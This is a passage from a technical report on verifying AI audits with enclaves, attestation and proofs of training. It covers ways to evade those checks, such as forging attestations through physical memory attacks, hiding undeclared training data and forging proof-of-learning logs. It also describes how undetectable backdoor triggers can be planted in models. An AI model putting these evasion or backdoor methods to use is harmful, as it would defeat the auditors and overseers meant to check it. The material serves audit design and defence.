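- The attestation identifies the exact weights and code of the model.
- It ties the result to an approved version of the audit.
- The weights and the tests stay confidential.
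- The hashes of the enclave's software, the model and the audit are public.
- The enclave keeps nothing from one session to the next.
- Users can verify that a reply came from the audited model.

They consider two kinds of adversary. One controls the network and can read, change or fake messages. The other has privileged or physical access to the machine and can copy its memory, restore it to an earlier state, or infer secrets from side effects such as timing. They leave out attacks that only stop the audit from running.

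The developer first checks the enclave's attestation, then encrypts its weights with a fresh key and encrypts that key with the enclave's public key. The auditor does the same with its code and tests. The enclave hashes everything it receives and runs the model in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which malicious code can't interfere with the measurements. It then publishes one overall score in a public log, with an attestation that binds the score to the hashes. If the developer committed to its weights in advance, the auditor can compare the hash in the attestation with that commitment. A further step lets users check which model is answering them.

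The enclaves in the prototype had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues added a preparation step. An enclave stores the full model's weights with fewer digits and attests that the smaller version came from the larger one. The attestation doesn't prove that the two versions behave alike, and in the team's tests the difference in behavior was noticeable.

They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could use only CPUs. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic conversations.

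| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, graphics chip, more precise weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Running the model without a graphics chip added far more to the cost. Schnabl and colleagues put the total at 21.7 times the cost of using a graphics chip, but that figure leaves out the enclave. By their prices, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using a graphics chip.

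At this speed, an audit of 10,000 tests with 1,024 tokens each would take about 64 days and cost roughly $590. FlashProve could prove the same number of answers from a much larger model in 26 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times, and later measurements are much lower.

Schnabl and colleagues also claim that memory encryption protects the audit from physical attackers. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual disputes this for Nitro, Amazon's system. The engineer writes that Nitro doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's enclaves do, and that it doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access to the machine. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone involved has to trust Amazon. Trusting Amazon may be acceptable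 when it has no stake in the audit, but not when it is the developer.

### Attesting what happened to a model or dataset

An auditor may want evidence of more than a test score, such as evidence that the developer fine-tuned a model (trained it further for a particular task) on a declared dataset. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that attests such properties for large models without revealing the data or the weights. It describes each task as an operation with inputs and outputs, and defines a property as a statement about how these relate. For fine-tuning, the inputs are the original weights and the dataset, and the output is the new weights.

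To attest a property, the enclave reads the inputs from disk and hashes them, runs the operation on the processor and graphics chip, and hashes the outputs. It puts the hashes and the graphics chip's attestation into a report, which Intel's hardware signs. The auditor can later check this evidence against reference values from parties it trusts, such as Intel and Nvidia, without contacting the machine. The system covers dataset changes, dataset statistics, training, fine-tuning, compression, evaluation and chat sessions.

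Some datasets are too large to fit in an enclave's memory. The Pile, a public collection of training text, takes up more than 800 gigabytes. Training software keeps such a dataset on an ordinary disk and reads records from it in random order. A developer that controls the disk could let the enclave hash the honest data, then replace some records before training starts. The enclave therefore has to hash each record when it uses it, but an ordinary hash of the whole sequence would change whenever the order did.

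PAL*M uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result whatever order the records are in. In a simplified version, the enclave turns each record into a number and keeps a running total modulo 100. If three records become 17, 42 and 90, the total is 49 in any order. If the developer replaces the record that became 42, the total almost certainly changes. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find different records with the same total.

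Chantasantitam and colleagues built the system on Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 and report that it adds less than 11 per cent overhead to common operations. They also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to confirm that the guarantees hold against an attacker who controls the host computer, its disk and the network. They assume the attacker can't tamper with the hardware, for example by swapping a graphics chip, and they rely on other defences to prevent leaks through side effects.

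The evidence covers only the operation the enclave performed. It can show that these weights came from that dataset, but not whether the dataset contains something harmful or whether the developer trained other models outside the enclave.

### How much an enclave slows a model

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai measured the overhead on the B200, a Blackwell chip. To isolate the effect of the enclave, they ran each job twice on the same machine, once with the protections on and once with them off.

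| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering prompts on one chip, with improved software | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Answering prompts with standard or badly configured software | 30–40% |

With the protections on, the chips calculate as fast as before, and almost all the delay comes from encrypted communication. Each instruction from the processor to the graphics chip took about 12 microseconds longer. In a test that imitated one step of text generation, the processor sent 181 instructions, and the step took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole sequence and sent it as a single instruction, the step took only 4 per cent longer. Training slows down more because the graphics chips constantly exchange results and must encrypt that traffic too.

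This puts white-box audits at a disadvantage, because looking inside the model means interrupting those recorded sequences. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested this on GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 chips. It attached vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out the numbers each layer computes. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform and so has an interest in a favorable result.

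The enclave made the model 33 to 38 per cent slower with the tool attached, while McCann-Sayles and Verma put the overhead for ordinary serving at 5 to 7 per cent. The tool's code accounts for little of the difference. When they switched off the recorded sequences without attaching the tool, the overhead was still 33 per cent. They suggest keeping the recorded sequences for every layer that the auditor isn't examining.

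These percentages compare the model inside and outside an enclave, with the same tools attached. The tools slow the model much more than the enclave does. In one set of timings, a job that normally took 0.45 seconds took 1.57 seconds with the tool attached and no enclave, and 2.17 seconds with both. At that rate, white-box tests in an enclave would take nearly five times as long as ordinary use. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for such tests. It rates the underlying hardware as ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

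For an audit that needs only the model's answers, the overhead hardly matters. Answering the 10,000 prompts in the earlier FlashProve example took about 22 minutes without proofs. A 7 per cent slowdown would raise that to under 24 minutes, compared with 26 hours for full proofs. The 24-minute estimate leaves out the time to start the enclave and check its attestation, which Asad and Grunseid didn't measure.

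### When the developer owns the machine

Chip makers designed enclaves mainly for customers who rent computers in someone else's data centre. These customers worry about hackers, other tenants or a curious administrator, who would normally attack through software. The cloud company has little to gain from breaking into its customers' enclaves and would lose business if anyone found out. A developer under audit, however, has a motive to break in, and if it owns the machine, it can open the hardware in private.

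SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that in 2025, researchers with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment extracted secret keys from enclaves on current Intel and AMD processors, and that the attack also defeats Nvidia's attestation for graphics chips. On Intel's processors, they obtained the keys that sign attestations and forged attestations that passed the standard checks, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A developer that did the same on an Intel machine could read the auditor's tests, run any model it liked and report any score, and its signatures would still pass those checks. The attack shows that whoever holds the machine may be able to do this alone, whereas Trask and colleagues assume that a cloud company would have to conspire with the chip maker. Because the equipment costs so little,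 auditors have to consider the attack even when the developer has no state backing.

The manufacturers don't regard this as a flaw they have to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope and that the company plans no mitigation. Intel took the same position on similar attacks against older chips and repeated it for newer ones in *TEE.fail* (2025). It advises anyone relying on an enclave to find out how well the machine's owner protects it physically. AMD did release updates for a different flaw that also required physical access to exploit, as its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes. But the 2025 attacks exploit the way the processors encrypt memory, and repairing that requires new hardware. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for that hardware.

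Software attacks also continue. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers presented one in 2026 that let a malicious host forge attestations on AMD processors without physically tampering with them. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research on how a host might infer secrets from an Intel enclave's activity, and recommends careful programming as the remedy. Manufacturers can often fix software weaknesses with updates. The attestation includes the firmware version, so an auditor can refuse any machine that isn't up to date.

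### Putting the machine out of the developer's reach

If the auditor owned the machine instead, the developer would face the same danger, because an auditor with the right equipment could steal weights worth far more than its fee. The obvious choice is therefore a **neutral, guarded site**, such as the data centre of a cloud company with no stake in either side. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attacker would have to get equipment past these, install it in a running machine and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know about it.

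Both sides still have to trust the site's operator and its staff. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes, so even a short lapse in security could be enough. The engineer also warns that a government can order a cloud company to hand over data and forbid it to tell the customer. Some frontier developers, such as Google, run their own clouds, so they would have to be audited elsewhere. But many developers want to avoid moving their weights to another company's machines.

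*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats physical security as a prerequisite for checking what AI chips compute. Inspectors also have to make sure that the guarded devices are installed and wired correctly, although they don't need to examine the inside of the chips. They can do this with existing hardware, but someone has to choose the inspectors and make sure the developer doesn't influence them.

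Guarding a site helps only if the attestation comes from a machine there. An ordinary attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is, so a developer could forge one on a machine in its laboratory and present it as the data centre's. **Endorsement by the operating organisation** is meant to prevent this. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation records the unique identifier of each processor it manages and signs a certificate for it. The auditor checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation, which took an extra five milliseconds in tests. A key stolen from a processor elsewhere doesn't help the developer, because Intel's or AMD's certificate ties the key to that processor's identifier. If a machine is sold or broken into, the organisation can immediately withdraw its certificate for the processor.

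AMD has a similar arrangement for cloud companies, and Intel has one that any owner of its processors can use. Sakurai's version works with both makes. All of them rely on the endorsing organisation to guard its machines and not want to cheat. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. If the developer is the endorsing organisation, its certificate shows only that the machine belongs to the company under audit, so the endorsement has to come from someone else.

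One scheme for **proof of location** that Sakurai reviews uses a separate security chip, found in many servers, that has its own signing key. The cloud company certifies this chip, and a signed link between the chip and the enclave shows that both are in the company's data centre. The check takes roughly a third to half a second. Like an endorsement, it requires trusting the cloud company, and it adds another chip that an attacker might break. Sakurai mentions an earlier attack on such chips that didn't require physical access.

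If the machine has to stay at the developer's site, the auditor can try to make tampering visible. **Tamper evidence** ranges from numbered seals on the case to sensors that record when someone opens it. An auditor that inspects a machine, seals it and later finds the seal unbroken has some evidence that nobody opened it in between, provided the developer can't copy or replace the seal. A seal also can't reveal that someone copied the machine's signing key before the auditor arrived, and a copied key keeps working after the equipment used to copy it is gone. Some Intel processors can discard their old identity through a factory reset. The auditor could watch the reset, seal the machine, and then accept only attestations from the new identity.

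A developer with thousands of machines may have tampered with only a few. **Inspecting a sample of the hardware** can reveal widespread tampering but is likely to miss a single altered machine. If 20 machines in 1,000 are altered, inspecting 30 at random has about a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one is altered, the chance is 3 per cent. The auditor can compensate by choosing at random which machine will run the audit and checking its processor's identifier. With one altered machine in 1,000, the chance that the audit runs on it is then only 1 in 1,000. If the developer alters half the machines, 30 inspections are practically certain to expose the tampering. The auditor has to guard the chosen machine from the moment it is selected, and trust that its inspectors would recognise an altered machine.

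The auditor can also run the same audit on hardware from **several vendors**, such as Intel and AMD processors in different data centres, and accept the result only if all the attestations agree. Schnabl and colleagues suggest this but point out that it makes leaks more likely, because every enclave holds a copy of the weights and the tests. Suppose there are three enclaves, and the developer has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into each, independently of the others. The developer then has a 0.1 per cent chance of forging all three attestations, but a 27 per cent chance of reading the tests in at least one enclave.

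In reality, the chances aren't independent. The 2025 attack extracted keys from both makes of processor, and a developer that owns all three machines could attack them all the same way. Using several vendors therefore makes most sense when different organisations hold the machines and the tests don't have to stay secret after the audit. If the tests must stay secret, the enclaves can split the secrets among themselves through secure multi-party computation, so that breaking into one reveals nothing useful. This makes the audit much slower.

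## Checking the declared training data and training run

Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves can show how a finished model answered the auditor's questions. But the developer may also make claims about how it trained the model, such as that it used no patient records. The model's answers reveal little about this, so the auditor needs evidence about the training run.

### Three claims about training

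A developer's account of its training usually combines three claims:

- The weights came from the declared data.
- The declared data have certain properties, such as containing no patient records.
- The developer used no other data.

A developer can prove that training on the declared data produced the final weights, yet hide earlier training on other data. Suppose a toy model has a single weight that starts at 0. Each training record moves the weight halfway towards the record's value. The developer secretly trains on a patient record with the value 12, which moves the weight to 6. It then trains on two declared records, 10 and 4, which move the weight to 8 and back to 6. The developer declares 6 as the starting weight and proves, correctly, that training on 10 and 4 gives 6. The proof doesn't cover the patient record because the developer used it before the declared run began. It also doesn't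 show whether 10 and 4 are patient records.

The developer could also invent a history that starts from 0. Two records with the value 8 would move the weight to 4 and then to 6. The arithmetic is right even though this training never took place. A false history is much harder to construct for a real network with billions of weights, and a good audit should make constructing one practically impossible.

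*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, describes how a developer could train first on data it had scraped privately, then on the trust's data, and declare only the trust's data.

Properties of the declared data are easier to check. Once the developer has committed to the data, a program can search every record inside an enclave or under a zero-knowledge proof, as in ZkAudit. This works for anything a program can measure, such as how many records name a particular drug. But checking a claim that the data contain nothing useful for building a weapon depends on a classifier, which will make mistakes.

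### Proof of learning

In each step of training, the software takes a batch of records, calculates how to change the weights to predict those records better, and adjusts the weights slightly. It periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) used these checkpoints to let a developer show that it had trained a model. They wanted to settle disputes over stolen models and check work done on hired machines.

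The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps, along with the training settings, a list of the records used in each step and signatures of those records. The auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps with the same records, and compares its result W′ with the developer's next checkpoint W. It accepts the segment if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance. To save work, the auditor re-runs only the segments in which the weights changed most, because honest training moves in small steps and a forged record is likely to contain jumps.

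The auditor also checks the starting weights. If they were random, they should look like draws from the declared distribution. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own. In the toy example, the developer would have to explain where the starting weight of 6 came from.

Storing checkpoints can be a burden. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints take 140 terabytes.

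The tolerance is necessary because two runs of the same training rarely give identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. But if the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, the result rounds back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 gives 0. Different chips add in different orders, and the small differences grow over thousands of steps.

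This tolerance is the method's weak point. It has to be wide enough to accept the noise in honest training, and nobody understands that noise well enough to rule out false steps hidden within it. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that includes several of the method's inventors, produced false proofs with a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed. They also found that a predictable rule for choosing segments lets a cheating developer influence which ones the auditor checks.

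An auditor can make forgery harder by requiring frequent checkpoints and by randomly choosing which segments to check after the developer has committed to its records. But Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a method secure without a better understanding of how networks learn. According to *PoLO* (2025), recent schemes that log and replay training still have problems with forgery, privacy and overhead.

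### Making training repeatable

If both sides could get exactly the same weights, the auditor could set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved this for small models. Their software computes with more digits than the model needs and rounds the result of each layer. Two chips' results usually differ only in the last digits, so they round to the same number.

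Rounded results from two chips can still differ near a rounding boundary. If the software rounded to whole numbers, a result of 2.4999 on one chip would become 2, and 2.5001 on another would become 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, on Shakespeare. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times.

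The main drawback is the size of the logs. For GPT-2 they took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step. But each step covered only 512 tokens. If the logs grow in proportion to the number of tokens, a run of 8.8 billion tokens, which is small by current standards, would produce about 340 terabytes. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged decisions per step, but the developer can't yet predict which ones.

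Exact repetition also makes disputes easy to settle. Each side builds a Merkle tree by hashing its checkpoints, then hashing the hashes in pairs until one remains. If the two final hashes differ, the parties follow the mismatch down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. This takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints, and a judge then has to repeat only the segment of training that ends at that checkpoint.

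However, the auditor must first repeat the entire run, which requires the developer's data and weights and as much computing power as the original training. The developer could also choose the rounding decisions that suit it. Srivastava and colleagues think these choices give the developer too little freedom to plant a chosen behaviour, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

Badash and colleagues don't need the logs. They ran experiments to find how the matrix-multiplication units in Nvidia's chips round numbers and in what order they add them, then wrote software that reproduces this arithmetic on an ordinary processor. For example, one generation of chips adds 16 products in two stages, while a later one adds them all at once. In 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, the software's results matched the chips' to the last bit. The developer can train at full speed,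 and the auditor only needs to know which chip the developer used.

This doesn't yet make a whole training run repeatable. Badash and colleagues haven't built their software into a complete model. Attention needs similar investigation, and training spread over many machines is still an open problem. An ordinary processor is also much slower than the original chips, so the auditor could probably rerun only selected segments.

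### Training transcripts and a neutral cluster

Jia and colleagues designed their method to stop a thief who wants to spend less than training costs. A developer under audit has already trained the model and may be willing to pay for a second run to hide the first. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) therefore asks for stricter evidence, showing that the developer reported the original training run and not a plausible substitute.

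In his proposal, the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order it was used, and the checkpoints. The developer could also commit to the settings and data before training starts, when it doesn't yet know the final weights and so can't choose data to fit them.

To protect the developer's secrets, Shavit proposes checking the transcript on a neutral cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the auditor only hashes of the transcript. Later, it loads the full transcript onto the cluster, which checks it against the hashes and re-runs selected segments. The cluster can also check compliance with agreed rules, for example by testing whether the data include code for cyberattacks. It reports only the results.

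The auditor can keep some of its checks secret, as nuclear inspectors do. The developer has to commit to its transcript before it knows which checks it will face, which may deter forgery.

Shavit also considers a developer that reports one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, the auditor can require every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. The developer in the toy example could then no longer declare 6 as its starting weight. The rule would also forbid legitimate fine-tuning of an existing model, unless the auditor makes an exception for models that have their own transcripts.

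The neutral cluster needs hardware similar to the developer's, and the developer must store its checkpoints until the auditor inspects them. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than a 20 per cent one.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned this proposal into a set of tests. The developer starts by calculating a seed from the data:

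s = H(H(d_1), H(d_2), …, H(d_a), r)

Here H is a hash function, d_1 to d_a are the training records, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer may choose to repeat an experiment with a different start. The seed s determines both the random starting weights and the order in which training uses the records. Changing a single bit of one record would change the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order. A developer that trained on one dataset therefore has no known practical way to find another that would have led to the same final weights.

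The auditor then needs to check, without repeating the whole run, that the developer really used the records in this order. It can do so because a language model briefly remembers what it has just learned. The model's loss on a record measures how badly it predicts that record. Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out records) − (loss on record d)

where the held-out records are ones the developer kept out of training. On average, memorisation of a record jumps just after the model trains on it and then fades. By measuring it for a sample of records at each checkpoint, the auditor can see whether the model learned them when the developer claims it did.

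The auditor can use the same measurements to detect skipped records. The auditor measures how much memorisation of the held-out records changed over one segment, and finds the level below which the lowest 10 per cent fall. If the model trained on the segment's own records, few of them should fall below that level, perhaps 1 per cent. If the developer skipped half of them, the skipped half would behave like held-out records, and the share would rise to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 per cent. Dividing this share by 10 per cent gives an estimated upper limit on the fraction skipped, which is 10 per cent in the honest case and 55 per cent in the other. A high limit doesn't prove cheating, but the auditor can use it to choose which segment to re-run.

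Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens, and saved 18 checkpoints. They also tested three models from Pythia, a family of open models whose exact data order is public. The largest had a billion weights. The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training. Measuring it on 1 per cent of the records and checking the seed took about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training, and did not require re-running any of it.

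The tests exposed invented checkpoints and transcripts pieced together from two runs. They also distinguished honest segments from ones in which the developer had skipped 5 per cent of the records. In other cases, the developer secretly added records to a segment, either 50 per cent more text of the same kind or 5 per cent more text from a collection of computer code. The memorisation test did not detect these records, because the auditor can't test records it doesn't know about. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it confirmed the mismatch.

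Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and don't claim to have proved them secure. They list several gaps:

- The tests miss small additions, so they can't detect a few copyrighted works or the examples that plant a hidden trigger. They also miss small direct changes to the weights.
- In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The data don't exist before training, so the developer can't calculate the seed from them. If new data arrive in large batches, it can calculate a seed for each batch, but this doesn't help when every step produces its own data. This is a serious gap, because developers of current language models rely heavily on reinforcement learning.
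- The auditor sees the data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest a neutral cluster as a remedy, but their own protocol doesn't protect these secrets.
- The auditor needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. Alternatively, it could ask the developer to repeat a segment and save more checkpoints, then choose a shorter piece to check, until the piece is small enough for the auditor's own machines.

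They also warn that a combination of attacks might defeat checks that catch each attack alone.

### How many segments to re-run

If the developer falsified one of N segments and the auditor re-runs r segments chosen at random, the chance of catching the false one is r/N. To catch it with 95 per cent probability, the auditor has to repeat 95 per cent of the training. Dividing the run into smaller segments doesn't change this share.

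The auditor is much more likely to re-run a falsified segment if the developer falsified many. The table shows the chance of re-running at least one falsified segment in a run of 1,000 segments.

| Falsified segments | 10 re-run | 50 re-run | 200 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 40% | 93% | Over 99.9% |

These figures hold only if re-running a false segment always exposes it, which requires a tight enough tolerance. Re-running 50 segments of a run that cost $100 million would cost about $5 million.

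Random re-running is therefore suited to checking claims about most of the training, such as that the developer used the declared dataset and not a different one. It is poor protection against a change confined to one segment. To find such a change, the auditor needs tests that take little compute and can be run on every segment to identify suspicious ones, but these tests are weakest at detecting additions small enough to fit into one segment.

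### Fine-tuning at language-model scale

A full proof of training would remove the need for sampling, but it is slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a zero-knowledge system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights. Their own method trained and audited a comparable step in six seconds. More recent systems, such as zkLLMPoT, handle much larger models. Some reduce the work by proving only fine-tuning. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, VeriLoRA, which covers a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the weights.

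Jin and colleagues combine sampling with enclaves in AFTUNE, a system for customers who fine-tune a company's secret model on the company's machines. The model trains on ordinary chips, outside any enclave, at close to normal speed. The software divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few training steps. It saves the numbers that pass between neighbouring blocks and sends their hashes to the customer.

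Afterwards, the customer picks blocks at random, and an enclave on the company's side recomputes them. The customer learns only whether the results match, so the weights stay secret. A model with 32 layers and a run of 3,000 steps would give 8,000 blocks of four layers and three steps each. One block fits into an enclave that couldn't hold the whole model. The numbers passed between neighbouring blocks have to match, so if every block is correct, the whole run is correct.

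An auditor could take the customer's place in AFTUNE, but two of its assumptions would then matter more. AFTUNE still compares results within a tolerance, because the enclave's processor rounds differently from the chips that did the training. It also assumes that the customer supplied the data and that the original model is trustworthy, but in an audit the developer supplies both. AFTUNE could then show that the declared fine-tuning took place, but not what the original model had learned or whether the fine-tuning data were acceptable.

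### Where the records came from

A developer that chooses its own training records can undermine even a valid proof of training. Certificates of differentially private training are a good example. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. In its simplest form, it requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

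P(model in S, trained on D) ≤ e^b × P(model in S, trained on D′)

If the privacy budget b is 0.1, adding or removing one training record changes the probability of any outcome of training by a factor of at most 1.11. Studying the model therefore reveals very little about whether that record was in the training data. The training software achieves this by limiting each record's influence and adding random noise, and the developer can prove in zero knowledge that the software did both.

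However, the guarantee protects individual records rather than people. If the developer puts the same person's details into 100 records, the factor for that person rises to e^(100 × 0.1), or about 22,000, which is practically no protection. The certificate remains valid because the developer followed the procedure. The privacy certificate that Luck and colleagues found vulnerable to data forging doesn't use an audit set, so fresh test cases can't fix that vulnerability.

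Digital signatures would limit the developer's choice of training data by preventing it from inventing or altering records. Suppose a hospital signs each record with a secret key before passing it on. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single character of the record makes it invalid. The developer could then prove, without showing the records, that every record it trained on carries the hospital's signature.

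A developer with signed training data could still leave some of it out. A lender, for instance, could drop the signed records of every loan that one group repaid. To prevent this, the data's supplier can commit to the complete collection, and the developer can prove that it used the whole collection or a sample that neither side could influence. Signatures also don't guarantee that the data is accurate, since a hospital can sign a wrong diagnosis.

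The privacy certificate needs a stricter rule of one signature per person. A registry gives each person a single key, each person signs one record, and the training proof includes a check that no key appears twice. The limit on one record's influence then also limits one person's influence. This works only if the registry issues no extra keys and people don't lend theirs to the developer. A person's details could also appear in somebody else's record, such as a patient's file that describes a relative's illness, and the limit would not cover those details.

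Such a scheme is feasible for hospitals or banks, which already know who their patients and customers are. Most web text is unsigned, so the developer of a general language model could use signatures only for the data it licensed or collected directly.

### Testing for undeclared data

An auditor that suspects the developer of using a particular record can try membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether the record was in its training data. The simplest version checks whether the model predicts the record better than similar records it was not trained on.

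A positive result is evidence, but may be weaker than it looks. Suppose a test flags 60 per cent of the records a model trained on and 1 per cent of those it didn't. If only one in 100 of the suspected records was in the training data, a flagged record has only a 38 per cent chance of having been in it. The auditor also has to know the false-alarm rate, which it can measure only with similar records that the developer certainly didn't use.

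A data owner can avoid this difficulty by writing 1,000 random sentences before it publishes its data, then including one of them, picked at random, in the published data. If a model later assigns that sentence a higher probability than any of the other 999, the chance of this happening without some influence from the published data was only one in 1,000. The developer can defeat the test by filtering out odd sentences, and a model may not memorize a sentence that appeared only once in its training data.

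A negative result proves very little, because the test in the example misses 40 per cent of the records that were in the training data, and no such test can find records that the auditor doesn't already have. Verifying that a developer didn't use a given dataset is an open problem, according to Reuel and colleagues.

If a membership inference test indicates that a record was in the training data, the developer may respond with a training log that doesn't contain it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) uses the definition from proof of learning, under which a log is valid if each step can be reproduced within a tolerance. This definition allows two valid logs, one with the record and one without, to end in the same weights. The log is therefore convincing only if the developer committed to the training data beforehand, or if something like Choi and colleagues' seed rules out a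 second valid log.

To show that no undeclared data directly influenced the weights, the developer would need an unbroken record from certified random starting weights to the finished model, with every step proven or exactly repeated. This record wouldn't show whether the developer had trained other models. Ruling that out would require accounting for all its computing power. Undeclared data could also have influenced the model indirectly. If the developer trained a second model on patient records and used it to write the declared training text, every step of the declared run would still pass verification. The auditor would have to ask where that text came from and then audit the model that wrote it.

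## Searching for behaviour that tests do not trigger

A developer without a complete training record can still submit its finished model for testing. Even if the auditor establishes that every test answer came from running the committed model correctly, the model may still misbehave on an input that nobody tried. For example, a developer could plant a hidden trigger that makes a lending model approve any application that contains a particular detail.

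### Why more random tests don't help

As calculated earlier, 10,000 random tests would almost certainly miss a trigger that appears in one input in a million. If the trigger appears in one input in a billion, the chance that any of the tests contains it is one in 100,000. The auditor would need about three billion tests for a 95 per cent chance of including it. Proving the answers to that many 1,024-token tests at FlashProve's speed would take one chip nearly 900 years. The developer can also choose a much rarer trigger, such as a long random string that no customer would type by accident.

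Testing a committed model on fresh cases still gives a valid statistical guarantee, because such a rare trigger adds at most a billionth to the model's error rate. But the guarantee covers inputs drawn at random from a population, and somebody who knows the trigger will use it on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train its lending model. The company plants a trigger and secretly sells loan applicants advice on which small details to change so that the model approves them. If the bank tests the model on random applications, it will find the model accurate.

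### The theorem on undetectable triggers

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can plant triggers that no practical test will find. They compare an honestly trained model h with a model h′ from a dishonest developer that keeps a secret key. With the key, the developer can slightly change any input so that h′ gives the answer the developer wants. The trigger is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

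|P(T flags h′) − P(T flags h)|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A practical test that flags 90 per cent of the tampered models would therefore also flag about 90 per cent of the honest ones.

The theorem's assumptions and scope depend on the auditor's access. For **black-box access**, it assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Digital signatures depend on them too. A developer can then add an undetectable trigger to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Without the key, nobody can find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones.

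Even with **white-box access**, where the auditor can examine the architecture, all the weights and the training data, the auditor can't tell the two models apart. This result covers only much simpler models, which have a single hidden layer with random weights. It also needs stronger assumptions, such as the hardness of certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points, which some modern encryption relies on. The developer can plant the trigger by tampering only with the random numbers, while running the prescribed training program on the prescribed data. A proof of training therefore excludes such a trigger only if it also shows that the random numbers were genuine.

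### What the theorem doesn't say

The theorem shows only that some triggers are undetectable. The black-box result covers auditors who cannot see the weights, so an auditor with white-box access might notice the trigger mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept, and leave open whether its triggers would survive training that changes all the layers, as it does in most real networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to deeper networks and describes an earlier extension to language models as far from practical.

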